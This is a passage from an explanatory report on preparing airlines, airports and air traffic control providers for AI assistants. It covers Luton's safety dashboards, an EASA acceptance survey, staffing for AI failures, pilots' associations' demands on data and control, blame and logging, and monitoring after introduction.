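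Neither study establishes how often pilots need to practise, because both compared pilots at one point in time and neither tested a practice schedule. European airline pilots normally return to the simulator about every six months, but that interval was not designed around AI. The UK requires controllers to work at least 14 hours a month on a sector, but those hours don't show whether a controller can still handle heavy traffic without help. IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association call for training that preserves pilots' core competencies, but don't say how often it should take place.

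An airline could test how often its pilots need unaided practice by training 90 of them to the same standard in handling diversions without the AI assistant. The pilots would then fly with the assistant, and the airline would retest 30 after one month, another 30 after three months and the rest after six. If nearly all met the standard at three months but many failed at six, the airline would have grounds for unaided practice every three months. An air traffic control provider could run the same test with controllers who normally supervise an AI agent, using busy traffic and giving no warning of when the agent will stop.

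## Organisational readiness: London Luton Airport, EASA's survey and the pilots' associations

Besides training staff, the airline, airport or air traffic control provider has to decide, before an AI assistant goes into service, how many people must be on duty when it fails, who is responsible for its bad advice and who may see the data it collects. It also needs a way for staff to report AI problems, some evidence that they will accept the assistant, and a rule for when to withdraw it. HAIKU's three main prototypes were too early in development to test most of these decisions, but its safety tool at London Luton Airport offers some early experience.

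### Searching for patterns at Luton

Luton's tool helps safety managers collect, categorise, analyse and visualise data, according to Linköping University's *HAIKU*. CORDIS lists it among the project's low-readiness cases at the prototype stage, but it was ahead of the three main prototypes when Kirwan reviewed it. Kirwan's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) describes the tool's early development without naming the airport.

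The developers hoped that a learning algorithm would find links between incidents and their possible causes without human guidance. At first it found none, because there were few incidents and the records described them in too many ways. Suppose, for example, that an airport has 200 incidents, 40 aircraft stands and 15 ground-handling teams. There are 600 combinations of stand and team, so on average there is only one incident for every three.

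The developers then showed the data to operational staff, who soon found a pattern by exploring it together. Kirwan doesn't say what the pattern was, but he reports that neither the people nor the machine could have found it alone. The tool became a set of interactive dashboards that operational staff could query themselves.

The dashboards depend on people asking good questions, whereas the original plan was for the algorithm to find patterns for people to act on. Staff need to understand data well enough to tell whether a cluster of incidents at one stand means the stand is dangerous, handles more aircraft or has crews who report more. The Italian technology company Engineering was to lead the project's data collection and analysis, and an airport that kept such a tool would need to employ or buy in that expertise. Kirwan's account covers the tool's development, so it doesn't show how the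 tool changed a normal working day or whether incidents fell.

Luton also had a group of 15 organisations based at the airport, the Safety Stack, that was already working together on safety, as Passenger Terminal Today reports. Many airports lack this advantage. Employees of several companies work around a parked aircraft, and each company may hold only part of the record of an incident. Without an agreement on who can see whose reports, a baggage handler's account of a mistake could reach the airline that decides whether to renew the handler's contract.

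### What professionals accept

An organisation also needs to know whether staff will accept a tool. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports on an EASA survey in which 231 aviation professionals rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI on a scale of 1 to 7. The table gives the average acceptance and the share who refused, meaning they answered 1, 2 or 3.

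| Scenario | Average acceptance | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating airlines to terminals and gates | 4.82 | 24% |
| Working with an AI that controls traffic | 4.78 | 20% |
| Monitoring a lone pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.47 | 35% |
| Checking radio calls for misunderstandings | 4.30 | 29% |
| Inspecting aircraft structures | 4.28 | 35% |
| Starting a go-around (an abandoned landing) automatically | 4.27 | 34% |
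| Using personal data to plan crew rosters | 4.20 | 38% |
| Taking over from a failed AI after years of little practice | 3.65 | 49% |

The neutral answer on this scale is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga states, so the overall average of 4.34 is only slightly favourable. Of the respondents, 171 (74%) refused at least one scenario. That figure is hard to interpret because the last scenario asked whether respondents would be ready to work without the AI. A low score there reflects doubt about their own skills more than opposition to the technology.

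Some people accepted a system without trusting the organisation behind it. In the monitoring scenario, 52% accepted the sensors, but only 37% trusted that their data would stay private.

Respondents who refused a scenario could explain why, and Berlenga sorted their answers into 2,395 points. About 30% concerned the AI itself, including its performance and the need for human oversight. Another 28% concerned its effects on people, such as intrusion, job losses and blame, while 11% concerned the use of data and 6% aviation safety. These are percentages of points rather than of respondents, so a few people who made many points could have a large effect on the totals. The 64 respondents who refused monitoring, for example, made 580 points, about nine each.

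Large majorities of respondents wanted regulation in every scenario where EASA asked about it, from 80% for gate allocation to 98% for accountability when working with an AI. EASA was the most popular overseer each time, picked by 52% to 77% of those who chose one. For rosters, 31% preferred other bodies, such as labour ministries and data protection agencies.

EASA advertised the survey to its AI community and through digital channels, and kept it open for three weeks. About three-quarters of respondents worked directly with AI, and 17% worked for national aviation authorities. Their answers don't measure what share of pilots or controllers would accept a system, and EASA's followers may be more likely than others to want EASA in charge. People also struggle to predict how they would react to a tool they have never used. The survey is more useful as a list of objections to address before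 a trial. An airline could, for example, ask its own pilots which guarantees would resolve the privacy concern.

### Staffing for the day the AI stops

The scenario with the lowest score also raises a staffing problem. In it, an AI has kept aircraft apart for years, and controllers have needed to intervene about once a year, when a cyberattack disables the AI in busy traffic. The controllers have practised in a simulator every three months, but 53% of respondents felt uncomfortable with their skills for taking over.

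Even highly skilled controllers could be too few to take over from the AI. Suppose a centre has 12 sectors and four people on duty, each supervising the AI in three sectors. If each sector needs two controllers without the AI, the centre would need 24. The four on duty could run only two sectors, leaving aircraft in the other ten without a controller.

The provider could keep more controllers nearby, give each supervisor fewer sectors, limit traffic or install a conventional backup. It has to choose before it cuts staff, because hiring and training controllers takes much longer than switching off an AI. A testable requirement could read: "Within ten minutes of an AI failure, every open sector has two qualified controllers, and the centre has safely moved traffic out of all other sectors." The provider would have to justify the time limit and show in an unannounced exercise that it can meet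 the limit.

Despite assurances that AI will not replace people, Kirwan expects commercial pressure to reduce staff, partly because pilots and controllers are in short supply. If an organisation expects to reduce staff, it should use the lower staffing level in its safety assessment from the start. Otherwise it might approve the AI assistant on the assumption that experienced people will be available, then remove them to pay for it.

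### Data rights and human control

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), focuses on data, authority and certification.

Airlines already record flight data to look for safety problems. Pilots agree to this provided the data remain confidential and are used only for safety. The associations argue that training an AI product on the same data requires new collective consent, regulatory safeguards and regular oversight. They also want the people who generated the data to share in the product's commercial value. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say manufacturers should not use pilots' data commercially at all. An airline negotiating with its pilots would need to know which rule applies.

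The associations are particularly cautious about heart monitors, eye trackers and other sensors that record a pilot's body. They want participation to be voluntary and reject any use for surveillance or punishment. Voluntary participation would be difficult for FOCUS, the startle assistant, because it cannot work without such sensors. If a pilot declined, the airline would have to let them fly without it or assign them to another aircraft, and the prospect of reassignment could leave pilots feeling unable to refuse. The EU's AI Act offers some protection because it bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that detected stress to help a pilot might fall within that exception, but the airline would find it harder to justify using the same readings to decide on promotions.

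The associations want an AI system to present options, never a single fixed outcome. They also want it to show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot would choose an option, start any action and be able to override the automation.

The COMBI trial gave this some support, but the Hanover result shows that pilots given a choice of airports can still follow a poor recommendation. The rule is also unsuitable for the last seconds before a collision, when a crew needs a single order like the one TCAS gives. It should therefore have an exception for narrow emergency functions with proven performance.

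Pilots' associations exist to defend jobs as well as safety. A rule that keeps every decision with a pilot also protects demand for pilots, and the associations' opposition to reduced crews serves both aims. Their demand for payment is economic. Kirwan notes that staff sometimes resisted earlier automation too. Electronic flight strips reduced the need for flight data assistants, but the strips proved efficient and effective.

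The associations argue on safety grounds that people who remain accountable for an outcome need matching control over it and an understanding of how the system works. They also argue that sharing decisions with an AI could blur liability and lead people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best action. These arguments don't depend on how many pilots an airline employs. Manufacturers and airlines have financial interests too, so a regulator should test each demand on its merits. Override controls and confidential safety data are directly linked to safety. Payment for data is a matter for negotiation, though pilots who feel exploited may stop cooperating with the programmes that supply it.

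Controllers face the same accountability issue. Kirwan quotes Marc Baumgartner and Stathis Malakis, who argued in 2023 that responsibility shifts towards the organisation, which must train controllers properly before it can blame them for decisions involving AI.

### Blame for following and for refusing

Their argument follows from aviation's definition of Just Culture, which protects people whose decisions are "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. If an airline has never shown its pilots how an assistant fails, a pilot who misses such a failure may have done everything their training prepared them to do.

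After an accident, a court or the public may blame a pilot for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice, which is Kirwan's double bind. Controllers planned to use HAIKU's runway assistant mainly when they were busy, so if an accident happened while it was off, someone would also ask whether the assistant could have prevented it.

| What the person did | Likely accusation | Information that would help |
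|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | "You should have noticed the error." | What the display showed and what other evidence was available |
| Rejected right advice | "You ignored a system that works." | The person's reasons and the assistant's past errors in similar cases |
| Left the assistant off | "It would have warned you." | The written rule on when staff must use it |

People who expect such accusations may change their behaviour before anything goes wrong. Kirwan fears that they will accept the AI's advice whenever a case is unclear, or file reports that don't mention that they considered the advice and preferred their own judgement. The organisation would then lose the reports that could reveal the assistant's weaknesses.

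In its survey, EASA asked who should be accountable if an AI controlling traffic failed and two aircraft came too close. Of the respondents, 39% chose the air traffic control provider, 27% the authority that approved or oversaw the system, and 6% the human controller working alongside it. EASA's 2024 guidance, however, makes the end user accountable at Level 2. The AI in the scenario may have more autonomy than Level 2 allows, but so few respondents chose the controller that an organisation should not assume its staff will accept EASA's position.

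ECA and IFALPA want logs that let investigators reliably reconstruct what the system showed a person at any moment. The system has to store the actual display, because an updated model might answer the same question differently. The log should also contain the input data, the software version, the stated confidence and the user's response. The Überlingen investigators had such a record of the TCAS orders, but a diversion assistant on a tablet may leave none unless someone requires it.

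A detailed log can also harm the person it was meant to protect. Kirwan compares an assistant to a "living" black box that could record decisions and the reasoning behind them, and warns that staff may see it as management's informer. The organisation should therefore give safety investigators access to the log, but deny it to line managers and keep it out of performance reviews.

The operations manual should specify when a person must follow the assistant, when they may reject its output and when they may switch it off. If it allows pilots to reject a diversion recommendation after checking the weather and fuel, a pilot who does so has followed procedure even if the recommendation later proves right. The rules have to be realistic, because staff required to verify every output would repeatedly break that rule on busy shifts.

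**Reporting categories.** If an airline files a bad diversion under "crew decision", nobody searching its database will find the assistant's part in it. Useful categories would include:

- wrong advice that someone caught;
- wrong advice that someone followed;
- right advice that someone rejected;
- an AI failure or missing warning;
- an unexpected action or handover by the AI.

Safety analysts should assign the category, because the person reporting may not know whether the advice was right. Reports of caught errors are especially valuable because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm, and the reporter has little reason to fear blame. Kirwan suggests that the assistant could record the facts of an event while the person adds the explanation, which would also make reporting less work.

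An airline can introduce all three measures itself, but they do not bind a prosecutor. Under the EU's Regulation 376/2014, member states must not bring proceedings over unintentional infringements that they learn of only through an occurrence report. But national criminal law still applies, and it is unclear how far this protection covers events that an assistant logged automatically. Only legislators can restrict how courts use such logs, or give firm legal protection to an honest judgement about whether to follow an AI.

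The law may also need to change to hold developers accountable for their systems. Kirwan opposes exemptions for them, and expects people to be quicker to blame the user once an authority has certified an AI assistant. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It should help injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer, but it doesn't determine whether a pilot faces prosecution.

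### How AI could weaken safety culture

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that shape how people in an organisation treat safety. Kirwan argues that aviation depends on staff who see safety as their own responsibility. If an AI assistant seems to handle safety flawlessly, they may come to think the AI is responsible for it instead. Staff who are unsure of their role or afraid of losing it could also become less willing to speak up.

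Managers could change too, in Kirwan's view, because they may find an AI easier to adjust than people and be tempted to turn its emphasis on safety up or down. For example, a manager who wanted more landings per hour could reduce the aircraft spacing set in a sequencing tool. A controller asked to do the same would probably object, but the software would apply the new setting. An organisation should therefore treat changes to such settings as safety changes, with a formal assessment and the agreement of operational staff.

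Kirwan also sees a risk that developers will consult the assistant's data instead of the people who do the work. Data can show that controllers often depart from a procedure but may not reveal the reason, for example that the procedure is unworkable in strong winds. But if used well, the same record could prompt the organisation to correct the procedure. Kirwan expects other benefits too, such as the assistant pointing out a risk the team has missed.

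The evidence for these effects is thin. Three specialists working on human-AI teaming projects judged how an advanced assistant might affect each of the 48 items in a EUROCONTROL safety culture questionnaire. They expected the largest effects on colleagues' commitment to safety, on Just Culture and reporting, and on how people handle risk. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* calls the results speculative because assistants with this much autonomy did not yet exist in aviation. Kirwan planned to repeat the exercise with about 50 pilots and controllers after they had used HAIKU's prototypes. An organisation could get better evidence by giving its staff the questionnaire before introducing an assistant and again a year later.

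### The first months in service

Serious errors may be too rare to judge an assistant even after the 6 to 12 months of close monitoring that Kirwan recommends in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Suppose it makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. Over 180 days, the expected number of dangerous errors is:

20 × 180 ÷ 1,000 = 3.6

If staff notice half of the errors, the organisation can expect about two reports, so receiving none would be only weak evidence that the assistant was safe. Ten airports using the same version could expect 36 errors between them, enough to start seeing which conditions cause them. The airports would need to agree beforehand to share their data, as the companies in Luton's Safety Stack did with their safety work.

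Analysts can also check every recommendation against what happened later, such as whether the forecast behind it proved correct. They should track how often people reject advice, switch the assistant off or open the underlying data. If controllers check the data for half of recommendations in the first month but only a tenth in the sixth, they may have learned which ones need checking or become less careful. Interviews and simulator sessions with deliberate errors could show which explanation is right.

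The organisation should decide in advance which findings would lead it to suspend the AI assistant, and who can do so at any hour. That person also needs the authority to reduce traffic or delay flights, because otherwise the staff on duty may have no safe way to work without the AI.
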